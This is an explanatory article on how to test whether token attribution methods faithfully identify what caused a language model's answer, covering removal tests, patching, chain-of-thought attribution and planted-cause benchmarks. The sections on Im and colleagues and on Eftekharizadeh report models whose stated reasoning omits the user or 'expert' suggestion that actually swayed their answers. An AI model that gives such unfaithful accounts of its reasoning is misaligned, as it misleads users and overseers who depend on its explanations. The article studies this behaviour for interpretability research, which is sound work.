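Another way to handle strange inputs is to train a new model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach for images with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the test mentioned earlier. To apply it to text, researchers use an attribution method to score the tokens of every text in the training and test sets, remove the top 10% from each text, and train a new model on what is left. If the attribution method found the informative tokens, the new model should be less accurate than one trained on texts with tokens removed at random.

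Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, ran this test on film reviews. The original classifiers were 92.6% accurate. Accuracy was 89.2% after retraining without a random tenth of the words, and 74.6% after retraining without the tenth ranked highest by leave-one-out scores. The highest-ranked words clearly carry information about the label.

But the new model can learn from words that the old one ignored. In the earlier example, the model reacts to "refund" and ignores "receipt", which always appears with it. A new model trained without "refund" will learn to use "receipt" instead and be almost as accurate. The test then suggests that "refund" hardly mattered, although it was the only word the original model used.

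*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) fixes part of this problem. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", correct scores may be high only for "great", and once that word is removed, a retrained model can still get the sentiment from "liked". The paper's recursive version of ROAR computes new scores after each round of retraining, so "liked" should be removed next. In a test on an artificial problem with 16 inputs, 4 of which carried the same information, the recursive version removed those 4 first, which is the best possible order. Plain ROAR did worse.

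No method was generally best across the eight datasets used in the recursive test. On the test's scale, 0% means random removal and 100% means immediate loss of all useful information. Integrated gradients for RoBERTa scored 57% on a task about pairs of sentences and −28% on one set of artificial question-answering problems. The removals themselves can also cause a low score. If they delete "bad" only from negative reviews, a review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and a model trained on the edited reviews can learn that.

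The recursive test still evaluates a type of model rather than a specific trained one, as Madsen, Meade and colleagues say. *GANMEX* (2020), a study of image classifiers, likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. That is useful to someone who wants to understand the data, but someone who asks why a particular model answered "Bergen" needs to run that model. Retraining a large language model for every round of removals would also be too expensive.

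### Averaging over what the token could have been

Instead of choosing one substitute, one can weight every possible token v by how likely it is in that position, q(v), and average the results:

score of token i = log p(y | x) − log Σ q(v) · p(y | x with v in place of xᵢ)

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) averages the model's output over possible replacement tokens, weighting each by its probability under BERT and skipping very unlikely ones. Each replacement it uses gives a natural-looking sentence, so the method avoids most strange inputs.

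It has a different weakness. The original token is one of the candidates, so the sum is at least q(xᵢ) · p(y | x), and the score can never exceed −log q(xᵢ). A word that is easy to guess from its surroundings therefore can't get a high score, however the model uses it. Pham and colleagues give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", which a classifier has to compare with a sentence about cars. BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in its position, which limits its score to 0.0003. They measured the scores in log-odds, where this exact limit doesn't hold, but "hot" and "air" still scored near zero. The scores stayed there each of the three times they replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which suggests that they reflect the language in the sentence more than the classifier. Easily guessed words are also common. BERT guessed the missing word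 correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* removes the need for a second model. It gets the weights from the model under study, using Bayes' rule:

q(v) ∝ p(v | text before) · p(rest of the prompt | text before, v)

The method has no settings to tune, but the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a prompt of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 1.5 million versions of the prompt. The paper suggests using only the most probable replacement tokens in future. It tested the method against others on seven prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. In most of these tests, the new score did better than the others or came close.

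A negative score means that the response would have been more probable, on average, with other tokens in that position. In one example, a small Llama model gave a garbled answer about a space probe to a prompt that began with "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. The model assigned a higher probability to a token that would have turned the word into something like "Sentence". Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" made the answer coherent. The non-word "Passentence" produced the same coherent answer, so even an average weighted by probability includes some odd text.

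They also found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones the model could guess from the rest of the prompt, and they take this as a sign that training had converged. But the limit above holds exactly here, so every easily guessed token must score close to zero or below. Part of the pattern would therefore appear in any model.

This average measures how much the token added for somebody who already knew the rest of the prompt. That is reasonable to want to know, but it differs from what the model would have done without the token. As with "refund" and "receipt", the result depends on facts about text as well as facts about the model.

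### The least damaging filler

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the value of a given part of the network with the constant that changes the model's outputs least, on average over a set of inputs. They prove that no other replacement that ignores the input changes the outputs less on average. This constant carries no more information about the input than a zero or an average does, so any extra change those cause must come from spoofing.

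The test used GPT-2 and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, replacing it with the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33% as much as using average values, and 18% as much as using values from a random other input. By this measure, most of the damage from zeroing a component comes from the effect of the zeros on the rest of the network, not from losing the component's information.

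Their definition also covers token embeddings, but it needs a collection of prompts. For the Lind prompt alone, the least damaging value to put in place of "lives" is "lives" itself, which does no damage. The collection would have to include prompts with other verbs in that position, and the result would depend on which prompts were chosen.

### Removing tokens in part

Soft measures don't require choosing a fixed number of tokens. They keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise set the embedding to zero. This tests sufficiency, while reversing the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens tend to be removed, tests necessity. To avoid choosing a fixed number, Dhaini and colleagues used soft measures alongside the ordinary ones, and described a variant that blanks out part of each embedding.

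*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that the comparison can favor a method just because it keeps more words. Suppose two methods rank four words in the same order, one with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the other with 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In the sufficiency test, the first method keeps 60% of the words on average and the second keeps 30%. The first will probably preserve the output better, but only because the model receives more of the input.

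Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(s₁^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

For π = 0.5, α is about 1.85 for the first method and 0.34 for the second, and both now keep half of the words on average. Repeating this with other values of π shows whether a method finds a few tokens that suffice or spreads its scores over many tokens. On Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, no method dominated the corrected sufficiency test.

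The correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't change the fillers. A sentence with half its embeddings set to zero, or with every embedding half blank, is still unlike anything in the model's training data. Huang and Chan do separate out one side effect, the shift of attention to other words, by using two versions of their test. In one, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text. In the other, it keeps the attention weights from the original run, so the measured change comes mainly from the missing content.

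### When deletion is enough

People who use deletion can fairly reply to these objections that deleting a word is still an intervention on the real model, and Hase and colleagues accept this.

Deleting tokens is the right test when the question is about the shortened text, such as whether a prompt can be cut to save money or whether a missing word in a user's message would change a decision. Deletion also works fairly well for single words in long texts. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by only 1 to 5 points, and by about 1 point for passages of some 300 tokens. Replacing the word with BERT's suggestions lowered it by 0.2 to 5 points, so the broken grammar did little extra harm. Deleting about half of the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Replacement did help LIME, which removes many words at a time and identified informative words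 slightly but consistently better when BERT filled the gaps.

The reply fails when someone uses the deletion to infer what a word contributed to the original answer. The prompt "She lives in and works in Oslo" does cause the model to answer "Oslo", but that answer doesn't show what the model would have said if the prompt hadn't mentioned where she lives.

The order of two tokens can also depend on the edit. In the Lind prompt, compare "lives" in the second sentence with "live" in the question. Deleting "lives" has an effect of 0.69 and deleting "live" an effect of 0.41. Now average over substitutes instead. Because the question asks where the architect lives and the sentence already says where she works, "lives" is easy to guess. Suppose the weights are 90% for "lives", 8% for "resides" and 2% for "studied". The average probability of "Bergen" is then

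0.90 · 0.90 + 0.08 · 0.89 + 0.02 · 0.15 = 0.88

and the effect of "lives" is 0.02. The question could just as well have asked where the architect works. If "live" and "work" each have a weight of 50%, and "Bergen" has a probability of 0.05 when the question says "work", the average is 0.475 and the effect of "live" is 0.64. A list with room for only one of these words would contain "lives" under deletion and "live" under averaging.

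Pham and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind between whole methods. They removed the highest-scoring words from film reviews, one at a time, and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. The numbers are areas under the confidence curve, so lower is better.

| How the scores were computed | Tested by deleting words | Tested by substituting words |
|---|---|---|
| deleting each word | 0.424 | 0.507 |
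| averaging over substitutes | 0.473 | 0.492 |

Each method scored best on the test that used its own kind of edit. An earlier study used only substitution and concluded that averaging was better. In principle, comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores have the same bias toward methods whose edits match the test's.

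## Influence that passes through later tokens

The fifth premise is that the influence on the answer began at the tokens in a compact subset. But information moves between positions inside a language model and through the text the model writes, so a token can score highly because it carries information from elsewhere in the prompt.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Take the earlier case in which the model responds to the Lind prompt by first writing "Maria Lind is the architect, and she lives in Bergen" and then giving its one-word answer. The word "Bergen" in the prompt can influence that answer directly, or indirectly by changing the city in the written sentence. We can separate the two routes by setting each city ourselves:

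| City in the prompt | City in the written sentence | Probability of the answer "Bergen" |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen | Bergen | 0.97 |
| Trondheim | Bergen | 0.95 |
| Bergen | Trondheim | 0.04 |
| Trondheim | Trondheim | 0.01 |

Let F(p, s) be the log-probability of the answer "Bergen" when the prompt contains city p and the sentence contains city s. If the prompt says "Trondheim" (T) instead of "Bergen" (B), we assume that the model writes "Trondheim" in its sentence too. Then

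total effect = F(B, B) − F(T, T) = 4.57

direct effect = F(B, B) − F(T, B) = 0.02

indirect effect = F(B, B) − F(B, T) = 3.19

We measure the total effect by changing the prompt and letting the model write a new sentence. For the direct effect, we change the prompt but keep the original sentence. For the indirect effect, we keep the original prompt but insert the sentence the model would have written from the altered one. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total here, because the prompt matters more when the sentence names the wrong city than when it names the right one.

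Even if the "Bergen" in the prompt had no direct effect and mattered only through the later "Bergen", it would still be the source of the answer. Someone who edits one word at a time in the finished text measures only direct effects, so they would give the later "Bergen" a score of 3.19 and the one in the prompt a score near zero. That ranking is correct for the last step of the computation, but it would mislead an auditor looking for the source of the answer.

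### A position holds more than its own token

The same thing happens inside the network, even when the model writes a single word. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing a model's internals, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how each layer updates the state at a position:

new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

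The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block transforms what is already at the position. After one layer, the state at "lives" can therefore include information about "She". In the last layer, the model computes the next-token probabilities from the state at the final position alone. The Lind prompt ends with "Answer in one word.", so the final position holds the period.

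A score based on late states could therefore rank the period above every other token in the prompt. Erasing the period's state would destroy the answer, but replacing the period with an exclamation mark would probably change nothing, because almost none of what the state contains came from the period itself.

### Activation patching

Activation patching traces where information sits in the network by copying internal states from one run of the model into another. For the Lind prompt, it works like this:

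1. Run the original prompt and save the state at every position in every layer.
2. Replace "Bergen" with "Trondheim" and run the altered prompt. The model now answers "Trondheim".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but at one position in one layer, replace the state with the one saved from the original run. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back toward "Bergen".

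Suppose the model has 28 layers, and that the logit of "Bergen" is 4.5 higher than that of "Trondheim" in the original run and 4.5 lower in the altered run. Patching might then give:

| State copied from the original run | Lead of "Bergen" | Share of the change restored |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4.5 | 0% |
| city word, layer 2 | 4.3 | 98% |
| city word, layer 25 | −4.3 | 2% |
| final period, layer 2 | −4.5 | 0% |
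| final period, layer 25 | 4.2 | 97% |

In layer 2, the information that decides between the two cities is still at the city word, and by layer 25 it has moved to the final period. Editing the text would have shown that the city word matters, but not where its information went. A map of only the late layers would have pointed to the period.

Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known application that uses the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which made "Seattle" much less probable, and then restored one internal state at a time. They call the recovered probability the indirect effect of that state. Their results suggested that early feed-forward blocks retrieve the fact at the name's own tokens and that attention later carries it to the final token. Replacing the name with another landmark's would be a more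 natural edit than adding noise.

Copying a state from the original run into the altered one tests whether that state is enough to restore the original answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the state is necessary for that answer. As with tokens, a state can pass one test and fail the other.

Patching takes one run per state tested, so testing every state across 30 positions and 28 layers takes 840 runs. Researchers therefore often use gradients to choose which states to patch.

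### Blocking attention

Activation patching shows where information is, but not how it got there. To test a particular route, we can block attention between two positions. We choose a receiving position, a source position and a set of layers. In those layers, we set the receiver's attention weight on the source to zero, rescale its other weights to add up to 1, and run the rest of the network.

For example, we could stop the final period from attending to "Bergen" in every layer. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.90 to 0.30, much of the information reached the period directly from "Bergen". If it falls only to 0.88, the model may still depend on "Bergen", because the city's name could have reached the period through the word "architect" in the question. We would have to block that route as well to find out.

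Unlike deletion, this leaves the sentence intact, and later tokens keep their positions. But it also has side effects. Rescaling the weights makes the receiving position take in more from every other token, while leaving them unscaled makes the attention head's output weaker than usual.

### When other components compensate

Disabling one part of the network may change what later parts do. Suppose an attention head, A, adds 3.0 to the lead of "Bergen" over "Oslo" in the original run. A later head, B, adds 1.0, and the rest of the network adds 0.5, for a total of 4.5. When we disable A, B receives a different input and adds 3.2. The lead is then 3.7, so A seems to have contributed only 0.8.

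If we disable A but hold B at its original output, the lead falls to 1.5, so A's direct effect is 3.0. Its total effect is only 0.8, because B makes up for 2.2 of the loss when it is free to respond. The total effect shows whether the model can do without A, and the direct effect shows what A contributed to the original answer. Similarly, if a backup marksman shoots only when the first one misses, the first can cause a death that would have happened anyway.

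When a prompt contains two pieces of information that are each enough to produce the output, holding later components fixed can also help show which one the network used. This stops the unused piece from taking over when the other is removed, but it also puts the network into a combination of states that might not occur with any prompt.

Later layers can also cancel a contribution instead of replacing it. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat a strongly active component as a cause without intervening on it.

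### High scores on whitespace

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied an influence they had added to the prompts themselves, so they knew where it began. They gave a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user also suggested that the writer was in the wrong.

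The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. A search of 500 responses to prompts with the suggestion found that Gemma mentioned it in at least 4 and DeepSeek in at least 113. The written reasoning therefore often didn't mention the suggestion, even though the drop in accuracy shows that it influenced the answers.

To locate the influence, Im and colleagues held a response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small extra network to edit the hidden state at each position in a middle layer so that the model would behave as if it had received the other version of the prompt. They used integrated gradients to score how much each position's edit contributed.

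The highest scores fell mostly on whitespace, punctuation and words from the question. In Gemma, 29.5% of indentation tokens were among the top-scoring 5% of positions, about six times the share expected by chance. In DeepSeek, 34.1% of occurrences of "wrong" were in the top 5%. Words that seem more relevant to the reasoning, such as "Analyze", were not among the most common high-scoring tokens.

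The suggestion led the model to conclude that someone was in the wrong, and its influence passed through the four spaces, which have no such meaning of their own. The effects there could be quite specific. In one case, a passenger had complained to flight attendants about a delay, and the edit at a single indentation token made the model more likely to write about the attendants' poor "behavior" than their poor "service".

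These scores describe the edits of the added network, so they aren't direct evidence about the original model. Half of the comparisons also started from a prompt without the suggestion, where the extra network had to make its edits somewhere else. Im and colleagues therefore tested the original models with activation patching, copying states from the run with one prompt into the run with the other:

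| States copied | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| the more influential of the two groups | 11.4% (whitespace) | 11.3% (question) |
| both groups | 16.2% | 19.3% |

The percentages show how much copying the states reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. Copying these states removed roughly 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the divergence as copying the same number of randomly chosen states. The whitespace and question positions therefore carry some of the influence, but more than 80% of the divergence remained. The study covers only one kind of suggestion and two fairly small models.

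### What stays fixed when a model writes

A model's own words can get much of the credit for what it writes next, as in the French translation earlier. Anyone who concludes from this that the prompt didn't matter commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. If the words just before an invented fact in a summary get most of the credit, the source document may still have led the model to write those words.

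As a remedy, Nguyen holds the written text fixed and gives credit only to the prompt. This changes which prompt tokens look important, as well as how much credit they get. On the 120 factual questions mentioned earlier, the rankings of prompt tokens with and without this restriction had a correlation of 0.63, and on average 44% of the top five tokens changed.

This remedy gives information about the prompt's influence, but it still leaves out the influence that passes through later tokens. With the written sentence about Maria Lind held fixed, the "Bergen" in the prompt has an effect of only 0.02 on the final answer. Nguyen notes that such scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the text already written, not its total effect.

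One alternative is to explain the log-probability of the whole output. Suppose the model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.92 in its written sentence, but only 0.02 if the prompt says "Trondheim". Changing the prompt lowers the log-probability of the sentence by 3.83 and that of the final answer by 0.02, for a total of 3.85, which counts as the prompt's influence. However, this measures how much the prompt supported this particular text, and the model might have reached the same answer through a different text.

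For that reason, Nguyen distinguishes between rescoring the original output after an edit and letting the model generate a new output. Both tests are legitimate, but they measure different things.

### Keeping the later steps or writing them again

The difference is easiest to see in a reasoning trace. Suppose we ask a model how many apples Ana has left if she starts with three, buys four more and gives away two. The model writes "3 + 4 = 7", then "7 − 2 = 5", and answers "5". We want to know whether the first step affected the answer.

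| Edit to the first step | Answer if we keep the second step | Answer if the model writes on |
|---|---|---|
| delete it | 5 | 5, because the model does the sum again |
| change it to "3 + 4 = 8" | 5 | 6, if the model continues from the wrong sum |

If we keep the second step, the first seems irrelevant, because "7 − 2 = 5" already contains everything needed for the answer. The answer also stays the same if we delete the first step and let the model continue, because the model can replace what we removed. Only the last test shows that the second step depended on the first. These results are illustrative, and a real model might correct the wrong sum.

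Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe earlier work that used both approaches. One method in Thought Anchors, a 2025 project by Bogdan and colleagues, masks one sentence of a trace and measures how the model's next-token probabilities change in each later sentence. Bogdan and colleagues also studied resampling, in which the model writes a new continuation. Macar and colleagues studied resampling too, in 2026.

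Resampling measures the total effect on the answer because the later steps can change. It also takes much more compute, since the model has to generate each continuation token by token, and estimating how often the answer changes requires many continuations. Even with 100 continuations, the estimated frequency of an answer that appears about half the time has a standard error of five percentage points. Keeping the original text takes only one run per edit and no sampling.

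### AttriCoT

Wei and colleagues chose to keep the original text. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt and the output into units, usually sentences or reasoning steps, and gives each output unit its own structural equation. A structural equation states how one variable depends on the variables that come before it. For output unit t, the equation is

average log-probability of unit t = γₜ + Σ αₛₜ · xₛ + Σ βₖₜ · yₖ

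Here xₛ is 1 if prompt unit s is present and 0 if it is missing, and yₖ is defined the same way for each earlier output unit k. The average is over the tokens in unit t. The coefficients αₛₜ and βₖₜ are the scores, and γₜ is a constant.

To estimate them, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and runs the model on the remaining text. Each run gives the log-probabilities of all the later units, so the number of runs grows with the number of units, not the number of pairs. A linear regression then finds the coefficients. If the regression doesn't penalize large coefficients, each one equals the leave-one-out value of one unit for another. A second version also removes random pairs of units, which doubles the computation.

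Wei and colleagues tested the scores on four reasoning models and five sets of problems. For each output unit, they removed the earlier units with the highest scores, up to 20% of them, and measured how far the unit's log-probability fell. In 19 of the 20 combinations, AttriCoT produced larger drops than the masking method from Thought Anchors, and in the remaining one the two were practically tied. On grade-school math problems with a distilled Llama model, the results were as follows, where higher is better:

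| Method | Area under the curve of drops |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 |
| AttriCoT with pairs | 232 |
| Thought Anchors masking | 196 |
| asking a language model to rank the steps (best version) | 136 |
| blocking attention in one layer (best version) | 107 |

AttriCoT had an advantage because its scores use the same kind of removal and the same log-probabilities as the test. The masking method instead measures changes in the whole distribution over next tokens. The poor result for attention blocking doesn't show that blocking fails in general, because the version tested skipped most of the later layers to save time.

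The scores suggest that models depend strongly on the prompt at the start of a trace, less as they build on their own steps, and more again in the second half. Wei and colleagues think the models may be checking their answers against the question, but have not yet tested this.

We can't multiply AttriCoT's α by its β to get an indirect effect, even though its equations look like a causal chain. α measures how much less probable a written step becomes when we remove a sentence from the prompt, but the step itself stays in the text. β measures what happens when we remove that step. Neither coefficient accounts for what the model would have written in its place.

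### Minimal cores of a reasoning trace

In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) looked for small sets of reasoning steps that are enough to preserve the model's answer. They call the smallest such set a minimal core. Their search resembles backward selection on tokens, except that it stops when every further deletion would change the answer. Like backward selection, it may end with more steps than necessary.

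Across six sets of problems, the search removed 46% of the steps on average, and the shortened traces kept the original answer in 86% of cases. GPT-5's traces for grade-school math problems shrank from 9.8 to 3.8 steps and kept the answer 96% of the time. For harder competition problems, traces from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters shrank from 10.2 to 6.7 steps and kept the answer 77% of the time. It is a little odd that the answer ever changed, since the search is supposed to reject any deletion that changes it. Perhaps the check during the search and the final test sometimes gave different results.

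Chowdhury and Manocha also measured the leave-one-out necessity of each step. They set negative values to zero and divided the rest by their sum. The top three steps accounted for 65% of the total on average. In a trace of ten equally necessary steps, any three would account for 30%, so necessity seems concentrated. But steps that can replace each other contribute little to the total.

The researchers describe their aim as behavioral and don't claim that deleting written steps reveals the model's internal computation. They also say that leave-one-out necessity measures what a step adds to the other steps, not its total causal contribution.

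Because the search keeps the later steps, it can also discard an earlier step that the model needed to write them. In Ana's problem, "7 − 2 = 5" is a minimal core, and the search would discard "3 + 4 = 7". But the model may have needed that step to write "7 − 2 = 5".

When one model read the minimal core of another model's trace, it gave the same answer about 85% of the time. We would expect this if the core contains enough written information to reach the answer. The result is useful for shortening traces, but it is only weak evidence of how the first model reached its answer.

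### Tracing credit back to the prompt

Several methods try to recover the indirect route without making the model write again. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this by linking every written token or sentence to everything before it. They start with any ordinary attribution method, set its negative scores to zero, and scale the scores for each written unit so that they add up to 1. For the Lind prompt, a simplified graph might have these links:

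| Credit for | "Bergen" in the prompt | The question | The written sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| the written sentence | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| the final answer | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

An explanation that ignores the written sentence gives the question four times as much credit for the answer as "Bergen". The graph instead multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the paths, as attention rollout does across layers:

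credit for "Bergen" = 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.74

credit for the question = 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26

For a longer output, let A be the matrix of all the links. The power Aᵏ covers the paths with k links, so the sum over all paths is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on math problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The graph improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, by 40% on average. In the best case, coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458. This measure favors methods that spread credit evenly over the relevant sentences, although a model might depend on some more than others.

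A second test replaced the highest-scoring prompt sentences with end-of-text markers and measured how quickly the output's probability fell. Graph-based scores did better than the original scores in all 40 comparisons on the math problems, by 16% on average. This is better evidence because it compares the scores with measured effects.

The multiplication still depends on strong assumptions, and Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's computation. The method divides a written sentence's credit among earlier text in fixed proportions, regardless of which part of the sentence the answer used. If the prompt's first sentence led the model to write "Maria Lind is the architect", that prompt sentence gets credit for the answer "Bergen" even if the answer depended only on the city at the end of the written sentence. Because every row adds up to 1,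 a unit also passes on the same amount of credit whether the earlier text barely influenced it or fully determined it.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several items scattered through a long text. They measured what share of the relevant tokens an existing attribution method ranked in the top 10% of prompt tokens. The share fell from 26% when the model answered at once to 9% when it reasoned first, because the method assigned over 90% of the credit to the reasoning tokens.

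Their method, FlashTrace, first scores all earlier tokens for the final answer. It then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights and asks what contributed to that weighted mixture. If ρ₀ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning in the first round, the prompt's final scores are

first-round scores + ρ₀ · second-round scores

In the Lind example, ρ₀ is 0.90, and "Bergen" again gets 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.74. Pan and colleagues used only this one extra round, though more are possible. In a long trace, some credit therefore stays with the reasoning instead of reaching the prompt.

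FlashTrace is fast because it combines all the target tokens before scoring instead of scoring them one by one. For an output of 5,000 tokens, it took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. But its scores measure how much of the target's internal state an earlier token accounts for, not the effect of removing that token.

FlashTrace's results depend on the task. When Qwen3-8B followed chains of variable assignments, FlashTrace placed 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, while no other method exceeded 26%. When the model looked up eight items at once, FlashTrace found only 7.5% of the relevant tokens. Tracing credit back through the reasoning made little difference in removal tests on math problems, where lower scores are better. FlashTrace scored 0.348, and a similar method without the extra round scored 0.354.

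*DeltaTrace* avoids the extra rounds by explaining the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. A prompt token's score then includes its effect on every written token, as in the calculation that gave 3.85 for "Bergen". The method also keeps negative scores, which mark tokens that made the response less likely. In the same removal tests with Qwen3-8B, it did better than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, scoring 0.232 on the math problems. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that asked for several items by name.

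These scores explain the text the model wrote, which isn't always the same as explaining its answer. If a prompt says "Reason in French", that instruction affects nearly every word of the reasoning and could get the highest score, even if the model would have reached the same answer in English.

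## How to test whether a subset is causally relevant

On an ordinary prompt, nobody knows beforehand which tokens caused the answer, so researchers can't check an explanation against the true cause. Instead, they plant a cause themselves and check whether a method finds it.

### Tests with a known cause

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text classifiers that predate today's language models. They inserted invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" into film reviews and online comments, and set each label to match the inserted token, whatever the text said. They then trained a model on the original data plus these altered examples. To confirm that it had learned the shortcut, they tested it on new texts whose labels also matched the inserted tokens. It was at least 99.7% accurate, while a model trained only on the original data was right half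 the time, no better than guessing.

Other shortcuts needed two tokens. In one, "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if another invented token was also present. In another, the label depended on whether "#0" or "#1" came first. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each score ranked above everything else in the text. The ranges cover the different datasets and shortcuts.

| Score | Network | One-token shortcuts | Two-token shortcuts |
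|---|---|---|---|
| gradient norm | BERT | 99% | 87–100% |
| gradient norm | LSTM | 37–100% | 50–56% |
| gradient × input | BERT | 29–59% | 31–58% |
| gradient × input | LSTM | 100% | 35–92% |

Gradient × input found every one-token shortcut in the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, but it missed many of the two-token shortcuts and did poorly on BERT. So a method that finds easy shortcuts in one model may still miss harder ones or do poorly on other models.

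The hidden-password prompts of Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the sentence with the password and the final question. For Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Method | Prompt of 1,000 tokens | Prompt of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| equal scores for all tokens | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% |
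| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% |
| attention bias optimization | 41.8% | 18.8% |

The last method is their own. It adds a number αᵢ to the raw attention score of token i, the same in every head and layer, and adjusts these numbers to minimize

−log p(answer | prompt, α) + λ · Σ σ(αᵢ)

where σ squeezes each αᵢ into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards making the answer more probable, and the second discourages boosting many tokens. The final αᵢ are the attribution scores.

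Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse on long prompts. For the better methods, much of the fall occurs because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens, whose small scores add up. Using the proportion of relevant tokens in the first row, we can calculate the ratio of the average relevant token's score to the average irrelevant token's. For AT2 this ratio was 3.3 in the shorter prompts and 3.7 in the longer ones, and for attention bias optimization it rose from about 9 to 12. These methods therefore distinguished relevant from irrelevant tokens at least as well in the longer prompts.

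A high αᵢ does not necessarily mean that a token had a large effect in the original run, because a token that had little effect then can still have a large one when it receives extra attention. When Zhang and colleagues hid three conflicting passwords in a prompt, the model favored the first. Extra attention to the second password raised its probability from about 14% to 40%, above that of the first.

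### Checking the measurement itself

A method can also look bad because the outcome measure is poor. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked for this with minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in one known respect. They either deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence or added a short clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral one. Their outcome was the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" in GPT-2 Small. It moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. Both rates are better than chance, but a measure that fails to move in the expected direction for about a quarter of known causes will also miss many real effects.

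They then tested whether attribution scores could pick out the internal features that an edit had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.79 for additions and only 0.52 for deletions. The study examined features inside a small network, not prompt tokens, so these numbers don't apply to compact subsets. It also found that three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but poorly with the measured effects. That finding probably does apply to compact subsets, so someone who runs several methods and finds that they select the same eight tokens still has to test those tokens.

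### A cause with a measured effect

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a cause to the prompt and measured its effect before testing anything else. Each multiple-choice question included the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In three models, this raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points compared with the same questions without it. When asked afterwards why they had chosen X, the models attributed their choice to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

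Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models' internal computation of this later explanation was still sensitive to which option the expert had named, by swapping one wrong option for another in the sentence so that wording, length and position stayed the same. In the model Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the internal state predicted the named option almost perfectly. Erasing it shifted the explanation slightly, but more than erasing a random direction of similar geometry did, which would normally count as a positive result.

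Eftekharizadeh also ran a stricter control, fitting another direction by the same procedure but with the option labels scrambled so that it could not carry the expert's choice. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of what had looked like a specific effect came from the fitting procedure. In a fourth model the result passed this test, but the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit for the scrambled control, which may explain the difference.

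Fixing the rules in advance also helped. In the fourth model, erasing the direction had a statistically clear effect on the preparation questions, but on the questions held back for the final test, the estimated effect had the opposite sign and was compatible with zero.

### What a pass means on natural text

Finding a planted cause shows that a method can detect an influence of that kind and strength in that model, but not that the eight tokens it picks from a real prompt caused anything. Planted causes are unusually easy to find because they are strong, sit in a few adjacent words and have no substitutes elsewhere in the text. Eftekharizadeh notes that a bias the model picked up in training may be weaker, more spread out and not tied to particular tokens.

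Failure on this test is more informative than success, because if a method can't find a cause we planted, we have little reason to trust it to find similar causes that we didn't plant.

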